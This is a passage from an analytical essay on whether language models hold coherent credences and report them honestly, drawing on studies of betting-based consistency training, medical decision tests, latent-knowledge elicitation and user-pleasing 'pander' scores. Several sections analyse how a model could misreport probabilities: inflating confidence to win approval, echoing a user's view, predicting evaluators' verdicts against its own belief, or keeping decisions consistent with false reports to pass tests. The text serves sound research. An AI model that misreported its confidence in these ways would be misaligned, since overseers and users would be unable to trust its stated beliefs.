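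Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family, and then tested it with "it is false that" in place of the trained phrase, "it is not the case that". The median profit with the new phrase was 0.005, far below the control group's 0.126 but well above the nearly zero profit with the trained phrase. This suggests that the model had learned something about negation in general, but that part of what it learned was specific to the trained phrase.

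A trainer can also let an opponent choose the questions. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new questions based on where the first model has failed. Dragonevskiy tested a simpler version. A small network divided its stake among four pairs of logically linked statements and four decoys. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the linked pairs, up from about 50%, without being told which they were. The language model trained against it became about as consistent as one trained against a perfect trader, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower and more variable.

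Such an opponent makes it harder for a model to be consistent only on familiar questions. But the opponent can't detect a coherent falsehood, because no set of bets guarantees a profit against coherent answers. Checking held-out relations has the same limit.

A simple check, asking about things the model can't know, catches some of these cases without outcomes. Dragonevskiy found that the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was close to certain about nearly everything, including fictional things, even though its median guaranteed profit over the main checks was almost zero, an apparently excellent score. SmolLM3, a smaller model from another family, was much more confident about real things than fictional ones, although its median profit was higher, at 0.019.

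## Telling a misreported probability from an incoherent one

A coherent forecaster could have given the conflicting answers about the bill. Suppose its credences are 0.6 for passing and 0.4 for failing, but it gains something by stating high numbers, so it adds ten points to each and reports 0.7 and 0.5. An honest forecaster with incoherent credences of 0.7 and 0.5 would report the same numbers, and so would an honest, coherent one whose read-out added ten points to every answer. Coherent answers don't rule out misreporting, since a forecaster can misreport both numbers and keep their sum at 1.

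To separate these causes, a tester has to vary something other than the question. The table gives the pattern that each cause should leave.

| What the tester changes | Incoherent credences | Poor read-out | Report shaped by a reward or a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| The read-out | The conflict remains | The conflict changes or disappears | The conflict may change, if the reward applied to only one read-out |
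| The reward or the listener, with the same evidence | Little change | Little change | The numbers move towards what is rewarded or welcome |
| The request, from a probability to a decision | Decisions conflict in the same way as the numbers | Decisions reflect information that the numbers lack | Decisions may follow the hidden credence, unless the model shapes them too |

A model can have all three faults at once, so real results will be messier than this.

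### A payment for high numbers

Suppose a forecaster with a credence of p pays the Brier penalty but also gains b times the probability it states. The gain might come from people who give higher ratings to confident answers. For a report of x, its expected payoff is

$$bx-(x-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives b − 2(x − p) = 0, so the best report is

$$x=p+\frac{b}{2}$$

If b is 0.1, the forecaster adds 0.05 to each credence before reporting it, up to the limit of 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 become reports of 0.65 and 0.45, which sum to 1.10. If b is 0.2, the reports are 0.7 and 0.5.

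Even a tiny payment for higher reports makes a small enough exaggeration worthwhile, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration while the payment grows in proportion to it. For example, adding five points to a report raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025 and earns a payment of 0.005.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove a more general result about AI agents that state their confidence before acting. A supervisor approves an action with a probability q(x) that depends on the stated confidence x. The agent pays a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence and earns a reward for approved actions. If v is the value of approval relative to the weight on the penalty, and v is small, the best report is approximately

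$$x\approx p+\frac{v}{2}\,q'(p)$$

where q′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with stated confidence. If it rises in a straight line, v times the slope plays the role of b, and the formula becomes p + b/2 exactly. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because any strictly proper rule loses that property once approval depends on the report. It does change the size of the distortion. Under the logarithmic rule, the inflation is roughly b × p(1 − p), so a b of 0.1 adds about 2.5 points to a credence of 0.5 but less than one point to a credence of 0.9.

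Many supervisors use a cut-off instead of a sliding scale. Suppose a program acts only on forecasts of at least 0.8, and the forecaster gains 0.01 when it acts. Raising a report from p to 0.8 lowers the forecaster's expected score by (0.8 − p)², which is less than 0.01 if p is above 0.7. Forecasters with credences of 0.72 and 0.79 will both report 0.80, while those with credences of 0.65 and 0.90 will report honestly. A large set of reports will therefore have a cluster at 0.80 and none between 0.70 and 0.80.

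The supervisor can partly correct for this. Lovén and colleagues show that, to act only when the credence is at least 0.8, it should raise the cut-off to 0.9. Forecasters with credences from 0.8 to 0.9 will then claim 0.9, and those below 0.8 won't, because they would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. The supervisor acts in the right cases, although many of the reports are false. If approval is worth more than 0.04, no cut-off works, because some forecasters with credences below 0.8 would gain even if they had to claim certainty.

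Comparing reports with outcomes can reveal inflation, but it takes a lot of data. By the paper's bound, about 2,400 resolved forecasts are enough to detect a five-point inflation with error rates of at most 5% in each direction. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. This calculation assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success. Without that assumption, the comparison can't distinguish an honest forecaster that is five points overconfident from a well-informed one that inflates its reports by five points.

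A model can misreport a probability without working out which report would earn the most reward. Lovén and colleagues describe the private credence and the strategic report as modelling conveniences, and argue that training on a combined reward can have the same effect as strategic reporting. They prove this for simple policies that add symmetric random noise, such as Gaussian noise, to an average report. When the average is calibrated, training pushes it upwards. As one remedy, they propose getting the probability from a separate model trained only on the Brier penalty. That model would need to know as much about the case as the model that acts.

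### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

A tester who doesn't know what a model gains from its reports can still compare those reports with the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues did this in four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, colic in crying infants, and fever in children. The heart and diabetes cases came from data on real people, and the colic and fever cases came from probability models built with a paediatric expert.

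For 200 cases in each task, the researchers asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate session, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. The separate sessions prevented a model from choosing a decision to fit a probability it had just stated. The researchers combined the two answers about the decision into one of three actions: diagnosing the condition, ruling it out, or deferring. They repeated everything five times.

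In one test, the researchers checked whether the decision carried information about the patient that the stated probability lacked. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 40 of them, and 20 of those are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The model has separated patients to whom it gave the same number, so something that affected its decisions is missing from the 30%. If the stated probability were the credence behind the decisions, then

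$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{stated probability, action})=P(\text{ill}\mid\text{stated probability})$$

because any difference in how the model treated two patients with equal credences would be due to chance.

The other test checked for monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and looked for relative values of the three actions that would make the average value rise from each group to the next. A model fails if no such values exist.

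Neither test assumes anything about how bad the model considers a missed disease or a false alarm, so both work even though nobody knows what a language model prefers. They require only that the model leans towards actions with higher expected value, and they allow for randomness in its choices.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the prediction's squared error.

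| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but the heart disease results don't, since even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out information that would have reduced its error by a tenth. The estimates of this reduction are also rough, with a 95% interval of 1% to 32% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on heart disease.

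The results were more consistent with monotonicity. Decisions clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and were compatible with weak monotonicity in 6 more. Only Llama on fever clearly violated it. Diabetes was the weakest task, and no model had a clearly positive result on it.

### Why a model might fail these tests

Either misreporting or random variation in the stated probabilities could explain why the actions add information. When the researchers repeated the same question, the answers varied with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. A single answer of 30% could therefore come from a patient whose answers are usually near 30% or from one whose answers are usually near 40%. The model's decision in a separate session can help tell these patients apart, even if the model never misreports. Averaging many answers per patient before running the test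 would show how much of the failure comes from noise.

A model's preferences could also depend on the patient. Suppose it underestimates the probability of heart disease in older people but diagnoses them more readily because it considers a missed case worse at their age. Its decisions would then predict the disease better than its reported probabilities do, even if it reported every credence honestly. Yamin and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. They count anything in the decisions that predicts the outcome as part of the model's belief, because preferences that could vary freely between patients would explain any behaviour.

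Poor calibration does not explain the failures. All 16 combinations still failed after the researchers rescaled the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies. The measured dependence rose in 15 of them, possibly because this kind of rescaling merges neighbouring probabilities.

Announcing a Brier-type score didn't reveal much misreporting either, because only Llama's answers changed by clearly more than they varied between repeats. They changed by about 22 points, while repeats had a spread of 10. On diabetes, they changed by 25 points, with a spread of 4. A model that was already reporting its credence had no reason to change its answer, so at least one of Llama's two answers was probably not its credence. For the other models, we also need a control that announces a score that rewards exaggeration, such as absolute error. If a model's answers moved towards 0 and 1 under that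 announcement, we would know that it responds to announced scores, and its steadiness under the Brier announcement would then be evidence of honesty. Yamin and colleagues wrote an absolute-error prompt but report results only for the Brier version.

They also tested coherence on the same tasks by comparing each direct estimate with the one the model's conditional estimates implied. The two estimates typically differed much more than they did for a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the most coherent, and models that did well on the decision tests weren't necessarily coherent.

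Incoherence alone is therefore not a sign of dishonesty. A model that bet on the bill using its incoherent probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 would lose money, but it would have accurately reported the probabilities it bet with.

### What a model can hide while passing

If a model passes both tests, an honest agent could have produced the same data. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets the two conditions if and only if some nearly rational agent with exactly the stated credences would show the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes. Without other information about the model's preferences, its behaviour on those cases can't show more than this.

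Misreporting caused by the fixed payment for high numbers can pass both tests. Suppose a model treats every patient whose risk it considers to be above 20%, but adds five percentage points to each report. A tester sees an agent that treats patients above 25%, and an honest agent slightly more reluctant to treat would look identical. A cut-off is easier to detect because it removes more information from the reports. If a model reports 0.80 for every credence between 0.7 and 0.8, its decisions can still distinguish those cases, so the information test can catch the misreporting.

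A capable model that set out to deceive could also act as if its false reports were true. If it said 20% while believing 60%, it would have to make only the decisions that suit a 20% risk. Yamin and colleagues say that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. But to keep up the deception, the model would have to make decisions it considered worse in every case that the tester might examine.

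### When training rewards the evaluator's verdict

A model could also misreport because of what its training taught it to report, even if it gets no reward when it answers. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every label in training is right, but the model later sees code with a bug that the engineer would miss.

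Their impossibility theorem, by which correct feedback can still produce a verdict-predictor, rests on these premises:

1. The agent has a single probabilistic model of the world, with the same variables as the developers' model, and makes no mistakes about what it observes.
2. An honest answer is the one that the agent considers most probable.
3. Feedback reflects the evaluator's best guess, which is always right in training but wrong in some other situation.
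4. The training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training. As far as the developers know, it may produce any of them.

As long as the engineer's labels are right, the verdict-predictor performs as well as an honest agent, so by the fourth premise the method may produce it. When the subtle bug appears, the verdict-predictor calls the code correct while believing it isn't.

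Indifference is the most disputable premise, and the theorem depends mostly on it. Real training methods favour some agents over others, and they usually start from a model that has already learned a lot from text. Training may nearly always produce the honest agent if describing the world is easier to learn than predicting the verdicts of a particular group of people, and the other agent if predicting those verdicts is easier. Because the premise is about what the developers know, the theorem is best read as showing that correct feedback alone can't guarantee honesty. This claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests, but it still matters to anyone who treats correct feedback as proof of honesty.

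The assumption of a single probabilistic model fits incoherent language models badly. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 that the bill will pass when asked about passing, and 0.55 that it will fail when asked about failing. Its best guess depends on the question, so the definition doesn't pick out one honest answer. Friedl and colleagues also set aside the possibility that an advanced system divides the world into concepts that its developers lack.

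Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't cover probabilities, since a model that is 51% sure a bill will pass and one that is 99% sure would both honestly say that it will. They also note that an agent may still have an incentive to be honest when evaluators make unpredictable mistakes, because its best guess about the truth is also its best guess about the verdict. But those mistakes can give it an incentive to misreport its probability. If evaluators mislabel a random 10% of claims, a model with a credence of 0.9 gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

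The premise about evaluators matters more for a disputed medical claim than for the bill, which an official record will settle. A model that had learned to predict the evaluators' verdicts might give coherent probabilities and make decisions that matched them, so it could pass every test described so far. A tester would need questions that the evaluators get wrong to expose it, with answers from a better source than the one used in training.

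### Reports that follow the listener

The probability a model reports can also depend on who is asking. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent opinion. They used 349 claims on subjects from nutrition to history, with about 32 prompts for each, from users who seemed to believe the claim, doubt it or be neutral.

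The models answered in ordinary language, without stating a probability. Two other language models then estimated the credence that each reply expressed. They did this by judging what a sincere person who gave that reply would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim were true. They judged the user's apparent credence separately from the prompt. If c is the credence expressed in the reply and v is the user's, the researchers fitted

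$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

for each claim. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. At a score of 0, the user's opinion makes no difference. At a score of 20, the reply moves a fifth as far as the user's opinion in log-odds. If such a model expresses 60% to a neutral user, it will express about 70% to one who seems 90% sure that the claim is true.

That is enough to reproduce the conflict over the bill. Suppose a model with a score of 20 would tell a neutral user that the bill has a 60% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing. A user who seems 90% sure that it will pass asks for the chance of passing and is told 70%. Another user, who seems 90% sure that it will fail, asks for the chance of failing and is told 51%. But if the first user asked both questions, the answers would be 70% and 30%, and a coherence check would find nothing wrong.

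A user's opinion can be legitimate evidence, so the researchers tried to rule that out as the reason the replies changed. They chose claims on which an ordinary user was unlikely to know anything the model didn't, told the models writing the prompts not to include new evidence, and discarded any prompt in which a judge found new evidence. Unlike the irrelevant notes that made stock forecasts less coherent, these prompts also favor one side of the claim, so the researchers could check whether the replies shifted toward that side.

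They scored ordinary conversation separately from instructions, in which the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true. For instructions, they kept only prompts where getting the claim right clearly mattered. The scores are for some of the flagship models of August 2026.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
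| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the study scored higher on instructions. In one example, a prompt asked for health signage and included an exaggerated figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it in the sign. The instruction scores are weaker evidence of misreporting, though, because text that a model drafts for someone else doesn't necessarily express the model's own view.

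The models' rankings are more reliable than their scores. Replacing one or both judges with a third model didn't reverse any significant difference between two models. But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 is therefore probably an average of a positive score on one set and a negative score on the other. The judges' ratings correlated with those of human readers at 0.77 for the credence in the replies and 0.83 for the user's opinion.

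Botas and colleagues measure what a reply expresses and make no claim about the model's internal state. A high score could mean that the model keeps its credence and changes only its reply, or that the user's opinion changes its credence. To distinguish these, a tester could include the same opinionated message in two sessions, asking in one for a probability to give the user and in the other for a probability to give an auditor who has expressed no view. If the opinion shifted only the number for the user, the model would be adjusting its report. If it shifted both, the model's credence may have changed, or the model may be adjusting both reports to suit the user.

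## Whether a model has a best estimate at all

If a model has no credence about the bill, neither 70% nor 50% is dishonest, because there is no credence to misstate. Careful questioning will not uncover one either. There are five main accounts of what could produce such answers. They make different predictions about how the model would answer further questions, and they differ on what it could honestly report.

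### Five accounts of the same two answers

The simplest account is that the model has one stable credence, say 60%, and reports it with noise. On this account, the honest report is 60%.

The model might instead have different credences in different contexts. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, whose views depend on how the conversation began. A question about passing might create an optimistic agent, and a question about failing a pessimistic one. Both answers would be honest, but each would apply only to its own conversation, so a report of either number has to describe the prompt too.

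On another account, the model has a range of probabilities, because its evidence is too weak to support a single number. If its range for passing is 50% to 70%, its range for failing is 30% to 50%. A model that stated the top of the range for whichever outcome the question mentioned would answer 70% for passing and 50% for failing, without having made any mistake. The honest report would be the whole range.

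The model may also have no credence until it constructs one in response to a question. Few people have a view on how many lamp posts there are in Leeds, but most could produce a number if asked, and a different question might have led them to a different number. Before the model is asked, the honest report is that it has no estimate, but once it has constructed one, an honest report gives the number and explains how the model reached it.

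Finally, a credence may be no more than the best summary of behaviour. Interpretationist philosophers think a system has beliefs and desires when attributing them to it explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. On this view, if 0.6 predicts a model's answers and choices better than any other number, then 0.6 is its credence, even if nobody can find that number inside the model. An honest report gives the number and how well it fits those answers and choices.

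| Account | Reworded questions | Exact repeats | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credence, reported with noise | Answers scatter around one number, whether the question is about passing or failing | Answers scatter around the same number | Choices suit that number, apart from random slips |
| A credence for each context | Answers move when a wording changes the context and hold steady when it doesn't | Answers agree | Choices suit the number from the same context |
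| A range | Answers stay within fixed limits | Answers may fall anywhere within those limits | Choices are firm when both ends favour the same option, and hesitant or erratic otherwise |
| No credence until asked | Answers depend on what each wording brings up, with no common centre | Answers agree only if the model reasons the same way each time | Choices may not suit a number from another session |
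| The best summary of behaviour | One number predicts most answers | One number predicts most answers | The same number predicts most choices |

Existing measurements point to different accounts for different models. In *Latent Coherence*, the conflicts between Claude Opus 5.5's estimates looked like scatter between wordings, as we would expect if the model had one credence and reported it with noise. DeepSeek V4-Pro's conflicts largely remained after averaging, which random noise can't explain.

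A constant bias could explain the gap. Perhaps the model's credence is 0.6 and it adds ten percentage points to whichever outcome the question mentions. But we should believe in such a bias only if it is about the same size on other questions, and most models' persistent gaps in that study had no common direction.

Smolin and Wilder's results fit two of the accounts. The hidden number they inferred for each case could be a stable credence, which would have to correspond to something inside the model, or just a good summary, which would not.

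### What would make a number a credence

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. According to the paper, the model's internal states do their job whenever they help to predict the next word, so even an accurate internal picture of the world would count as a success only because it helped with prediction.

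On this view, such a model is arational, like a toaster, so standards of coherence don't apply to it. If its training text contained equally confident predictions that the bill would pass and that it would fail, the model might be working well even if it leaned towards "yes" on both questions.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that further training can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. When people reward the model for truthful answers, those states acquire the function of being true. Training the model on text selected for its truth, or connecting it to a camera, might have the same effect. Coherence then matters because of the dominance theorem. A model that aims at accuracy shouldn't assign 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation when 0.6 and 0.4 are certain to score better.

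To measure the strength of a belief p, they generalise the "True" read-out. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every reply that assents, as(p), and every reply that dissents, ds(p), and define the credence as

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

The formula excludes refusals and evasions. It also excludes phrases such as "I am quite sure", because whether a model's expressed confidence matches its credence is a separate question. This partly answers Keeling and Street's puzzle about how to count "probably". By design, the definition allows a claim and its negation to have credences that don't sum to 1, since coherence is a standard that credences can fail to meet. The bill's 0.7 and 0.5 could both be credences in this sense.

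The training that is supposed to make beliefs possible can also make this measure inaccurate. If trainers reward correct yes-or-no answers, a model with a credence of 0.7 does best by always saying "yes", so training would push the formula's result towards near-certainty. The definition also fails, as its authors say, for a model that has learned to lie.

Even when coherence norms apply, a contradiction is hard to interpret. A model trained first on inconsistent text and then for truthfulness may contradict itself because it is irrational, or because it learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate these causes by training models from scratch on text whose coherence they control. They report that in related experiments, a model's internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was.

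Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people track the truth, at least in some areas, as a by-product. A text predictor could do the same. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that using truth as a means isn't the same as having truth as a standard. That difference matters for a theory of belief, but much less for someone who wants a forecast, as long as the internal state is reliably accurate and the model uses it.

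Herrmann and Levinstein share Yamin and colleagues' doubt that anyone can offer a language model a credible reward for honesty. They propose looking inside the model instead, where researchers can read every internal value, alter it and watch how the output changes. A representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

- accuracy, which means that it tends to be right;
- coherence;
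- uniformity, which means that it works the same way across different subjects;
- use, which means that the model relies on it to produce its output.

Farquhar and colleagues' probes show why coherence alone isn't enough to establish that a model has a best estimate. A probe that had learned to predict what a character called Alice thought could give perfectly coherent answers without tracking anything the model used as its own view.

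A researcher could look for an internal state that seems to represent the bill passing and strengthen that state. If the model has one credence and uses it for both questions, the 70% for passing should rise and the 50% for failing should fall. If only the answer for passing changes, the two answers probably come from separate states. Since a model can meet the criteria to varying degrees, it may have a credence about the bill to some extent.

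### From predicting words to stating probabilities

Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor can't give coherent probabilities, however large it is. The argument assumes that the model is uncertain about which probability statement should come next, and that it gives equal probability to answers with the same meaning, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence. For example, "yes" must be as probable after "Is it true?" as "no" is after "Is it not true?".

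Suppose a model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about a bill. The numbers are Goldstein's, applied here to dates.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | Passes by June | Passes later | Passes at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Slow | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Early or never | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable reply, its estimates are 30% for passing in June and 40% for passing later. But its estimate for passing at some point is also 30%, because two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 lead to that number. If tickets paying 100 dollars were priced at these estimates, a bettor could sell the model one on June and one on later for 70 dollars in total, buy one on passing at some point for 30 dollars, and keep 40 dollars whatever happened.

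A person with the same uncertainty would take a weighted average across the hypotheses. The chance of passing in June would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. The chance of passing later would be 25%, and the chance of passing at some point would be the sum of the two, 46%.

The incoherence comes from the step that turns a spread of possible replies into one stated number. Goldstein is right that choosing replies at random makes individual answers even less consistent, but at a temperature of 1, the averages of many random replies are exactly 21%, 25% and 46%. The model in this example has a good, coherent estimate that it never outputs. The inconsistency of individual answers is a reason to repeat questions, but not a reason to think the estimate doesn't exist.

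Goldstein's mechanism also can't produce the original conflict over the bill. If word probabilities respect meaning (semantic coherence), a model is as likely to reply "70%" when asked whether the bill will pass as it is to reply "30%" when asked whether it will fail. So if 70% is its most probable reply to the first question, 30% is its most probable reply to the second. A model whose answers average 70% and 50% must be violating semantic coherence.

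The "never" in Goldstein's title depends on assuming that the model is uncertain. In the general version of the argument, the most probable hypothesis has a weight below one half, and the others agree on a combined claim but disagree about its parts. Goldstein expects such cases to be common, because varied text rewards a model for spreading its predictions. But text predictors can be nearly certain when the context determines the answer, as after "7 × 8 =". A model that writes out a calculation before answering may also be nearly certain of the final number. Goldstein accepts that a model can similarly be coherent within a conversation, because if it can see its earlier answers of 30% and 40%, only one answer for the combined claim is consistent with them.

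Training on outcomes should also narrow the spread of a model's answers. If 21% of such bills pass by June, a model gets the best average Brier score by always saying 21%. The incentive is weak, though, because always saying 30% adds only 0.0081 to the average penalty. Goldstein's argument depends on the model's word probabilities being spread out, which this later training can change. Goldstein treats such training as irrelevant because the model still chooses words by their probability.

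Goldstein grants that coherent credences could exist inside a model whose outputs conflict, but denies that they would be beliefs. In people, beliefs combine with desires to determine which action is worth most, whereas a language model's output depends on which words are most probable. Goldstein concedes that a network could in principle calculate value before it sets the probabilities, but replies that its outputs would still be incoherent. This reply is only as strong as the argument that the outputs are incoherent.

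Goldstein adds that interpretationists may have reason to doubt that language models could have beliefs. A model's word probabilities fully explain its incoherent choices, so there is no need to describe those choices as sensible behaviour plus noise. But brain activity may fully explain people's choices too, and it is still useful to say what people believe. The better test is how well a single credence predicts the model's answers to new questions.

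### Better and worse estimates without coherence

A model that will never be fully coherent can still have a better or worse estimate. The philosopher Julia Staffel measures a person's incoherence by the distance from their credences to the nearest coherent ones. Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that this approach is attractive because moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences can reduce both inaccuracy and exposure to Dutch books, even for someone who stops partway.

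If the bill's probabilities move from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.45, they still add up to 1.1, but the Brier penalty falls from 0.34 to 0.325 if the bill passes, and from 0.74 to 0.725 if it fails. This move is halfway to 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent, and it achieves three-quarters of the improvement that moving all the way would. If each bet has a maximum stake of 1, the largest sure loss also falls, from 0.2 to 0.1. De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that this loss equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent.

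The nearest coherent credences may not be the best ones, as Konek shows with the example of a coin. Joshua knows that the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers his Brier penalty from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails have an expected penalty of 0.32, and he knows enough to choose them.

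Moving to the nearest pair could also spoil a good decision. Suppose one option pays Joshua 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while another loses him 1 on heads and pays him 6 on tails. With his correct credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average compared with 3.8. With a credence of 0.5, he would choose the first. Konek concludes that a Dutch book is a sure sign of a flaw, but that the size of the sure loss doesn't measure how well credences guide action. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 are open to a Dutch book but would still serve Joshua better than 0.5 and 0.5.

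An incoherent set of answers can therefore contain one very good estimate. If an analyst knows from resolved questions that a model is accurate about passing but poor about failing, they should keep the 70% for passing and discard the 50% for failing. Without that information, a compromise between the two makes sense.

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that new evidence can reverse a ranking by degree of incoherence. Two people, A and B, hold opinions about a coin whose chance of landing tails is θ. A gives each possible value of θ a weight of 1/(1 − θ), and B gives it a weight of 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Coherent weights would total 1 over all values of θ. B's weights total π, or about 3.14, and A's total is infinite, so B is closer to coherence.

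They toss the coin once. Each multiplies their weights by θ if it lands tails, or by 1 − θ if it lands heads, and neither rescales the result. B's weights then total π/2 either way. A's total is still infinite after tails, but after heads A's weights become 1 for every value of θ, so they total 1 and A is perfectly coherent. A has gone from being less coherent than B to being more coherent only because the coin landed heads. Babic argues that judgements about who is more rational shouldn't depend on luck.

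The reversal depends on not rescaling the updated credences to total 1, and skipping that step would make even a coherent forecaster look incoherent. In the earlier example, the committee has a 0.9 chance of approving a bill that passes and a 0.3 chance of approving one that fails. After an approval, coherent credences of 0.7 in passing and 0.3 in failing would become 0.63 and 0.09 without rescaling, which total 0.72. Dividing by that total gives the correct 0.875 for passing. Babic leaves this step out because it would erase the incoherence that the measure is meant to compare. He adds that if people do rescale, their earlier degree of incoherence stops mattering as soon as they learn something.

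De Bona and Staffel offer another way to update. They judge a plan for responding to evidence by how much sure loss it adds to the loss already present. In their example, someone has a credence of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", and 0.9 in B, although the first two should add up to the third. After learning B, this person could coherently assign 0.5 to both A and not-A, or 0.3 to A and 0.7 to not-A. The even split seems better because the person considered the two possibilities equally likely before. With a rule like this, an incoherent forecaster can still respond to evidence well or badly, which is enough for a useful notion of a better estimate.

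Babic's objection matters when ranking language models by coherence, because a model that seems more coherent on questions alone may not stay ahead once users supply documents. Nothing rescales a model's answers across separate sessions, and evidence can make them less coherent, as a news headline did to GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts by a wide margin. In 2024, Hofweber and colleagues doubted that norms for updating applied to language models at all, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for one. What counts as evidence is clearer for forecasting systems that read the news before they answer.

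### Scoring a range

If a model's state is a range of probabilities, a single number leaves part of it out. The model can be asked for both ends of the range instead, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) prove in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no continuous, single-number score is strictly proper for ranges.

Scoring rules for probability ranges can reward dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster reports a range from p to q, and the rule uses whichever end is more favourable, giving a Brier penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The range from 0 to 1 then never gets a penalty, so any forecaster can minimise their penalty by reporting it, whatever they believe. Adding the width, q − p, to the penalty discourages this, but it also discourages honest ranges. A range from 0.25 to 0.75 gets a penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625 whether or not the event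 happens, while a plain 0.5 gets 0.25, so a forecaster who really has that range does better by reporting 0.5.

Other formulas fail too, because they all leave somebody without a strict reason to be honest. The argument is geometric. Every report about an event has two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, so we can plot it as a point on a graph. Under a continuous, strictly proper score, the single-number reports form a curve. If the point for a range lies above the curve, some single number does at least as well in both outcomes. If it lies below, someone with a single credence would do better by claiming to have the range. If it lies on the curve, the range ties with a single number.

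Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this by keeping two scores separate. The lower end, x, and the upper end, y, get these penalties:

| Report | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end, x | (1 − x)² | 1 + x² |
| Upper end, y | 1 + (1 − y)² | y² |

The comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The second score matters only when two reports tie on the first.

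The method also needs a rule for how someone with a range makes choices. One such rule judges each report by its worst expected penalty across the range and picks the report whose worst case is best. For a given probability P, the expected penalty on the lower end is

$$P(1-x)^2+(1-P)(1+x^2)=1-2Px+x^2$$

This is worst at the lowest probability in the range, p. There, the expression is smallest when x = p, so the forecaster reports the lower end honestly. The same reasoning applies to the upper end. A forecaster whose range for the bill is 0.5 to 0.7 would report those limits.

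Adding the two scores would bring back the original problem. A forecaster who knew nothing about an event and honestly reported a range from 0 to 1 would get a total penalty of 2 whether or not the event happened, while reporting 0.5 for both ends would give a penalty of 1.5.

This solution doesn't carry over to training on outcomes. If a fraction f of similar bills pass, the average penalty on the lower end is 1 − 2fx + x², which is smallest at x = f, and the average penalty on the upper end is smallest at y = f. Even if a trainer scored the two ends separately, both would move towards the observed frequency and the range would close. The lexicographic score suits a forecaster that already has a range and guards against its worst case, but there is no obvious way to use it to teach a model to have a range.

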